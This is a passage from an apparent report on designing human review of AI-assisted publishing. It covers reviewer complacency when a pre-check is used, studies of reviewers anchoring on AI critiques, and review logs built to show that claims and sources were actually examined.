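A pre-check can make the whole gate weaker if reviewers stop looking for what it missed. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 70% of 50 errors, so 15 are published. If a pre-check finds 20 of the 50 and reviewers fix all of those, 30 remain. Nine are published if reviewers still catch 70% of the remainder, 15 if they relax and catch 50%, and 21 if they catch 30%. A pre-check that finds at least 70% of the errors can't lead to more published errors than human review alone, provided that reviewers act on its correct flags.

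In the closest test, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed code with planted defects, some starting from an automated review. Those who started from one found barely any planted defects beyond the ones it listed, and no more in total than developers who worked without it. The automated reviews came from an older model, and a better one would raise the total, but the developers' habit of stopping at the listed defects could persist. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a small study of scientific reviewing, raises a similar concern that a very detailed AI critique may steer the human reviewer through its choice of issues.

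A better-designed review tool may help reviewers find more faults. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing many AI-generated explanations and the automated scores that rate them. Participants found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. Because they were examining sets of outputs, the result is more relevant to auditing published texts than to approving one draft.

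Together with the results from Google DeepMind, this evidence favours dividing the work by type of error. Software can clear mechanical faults such as broken links before the review starts. For questions of substance, the reviewer should read the text before seeing the AI's objections, which should quote the sources and give no overall verdict. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also concludes that current models may be useful for generating comments under human oversight, but not as screeners. In any case, automated review alone would not exempt a text from an AI label under the EU's guidelines.

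### Records that show an examination

A record that links an approval to specific claims and sources is more useful than a record of how long the review took, because it can show what the reviewer examined.

| Record | What a click leaves | What an examination leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The title of the draft | The exact version that the reviewer approved |
| Claims | One approval for the whole draft | A result for each high-risk claim: confirmed, changed or not checked |
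| Sources | No source opened | The passage that supports each confirmed claim |
| AI flags | All flags dismissed together | A short reason for each flag that the reviewer overruled |
| Conditions | Nothing | Time since the last break and the number of drafts already reviewed that day |

"Not checked" has to be an acceptable answer. Otherwise a reviewer who runs out of time must either hold the draft or make a false record, and the organisation loses its best evidence that the workload is too high.

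Reviewers can also fake a detailed log by opening every link without reading. Asking them for something they can't get from the draft makes this harder. For the heating grant, the officer would type the income limit from the rules before the software showed her the draft's figure. If she enters £21,000 and the draft has £31,000, the software can stop the release even if she doesn't notice the difference. This takes more effort, so it is best kept for the few claims that could do serious harm. It also adds work to approving a claim, whereas Beck's typing requirement added work to rejecting one.

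Coney suggests recording how confident reviewers are before and after they check an AI's work. High confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency, as it was among the physicians in Biro's study. Seeded errors can also test the log. If reviewers who open every source catch no more of these errors than those who open none, the log is recording clicks rather than careful checking, and the organisation needs to change what it asks reviewers to do.
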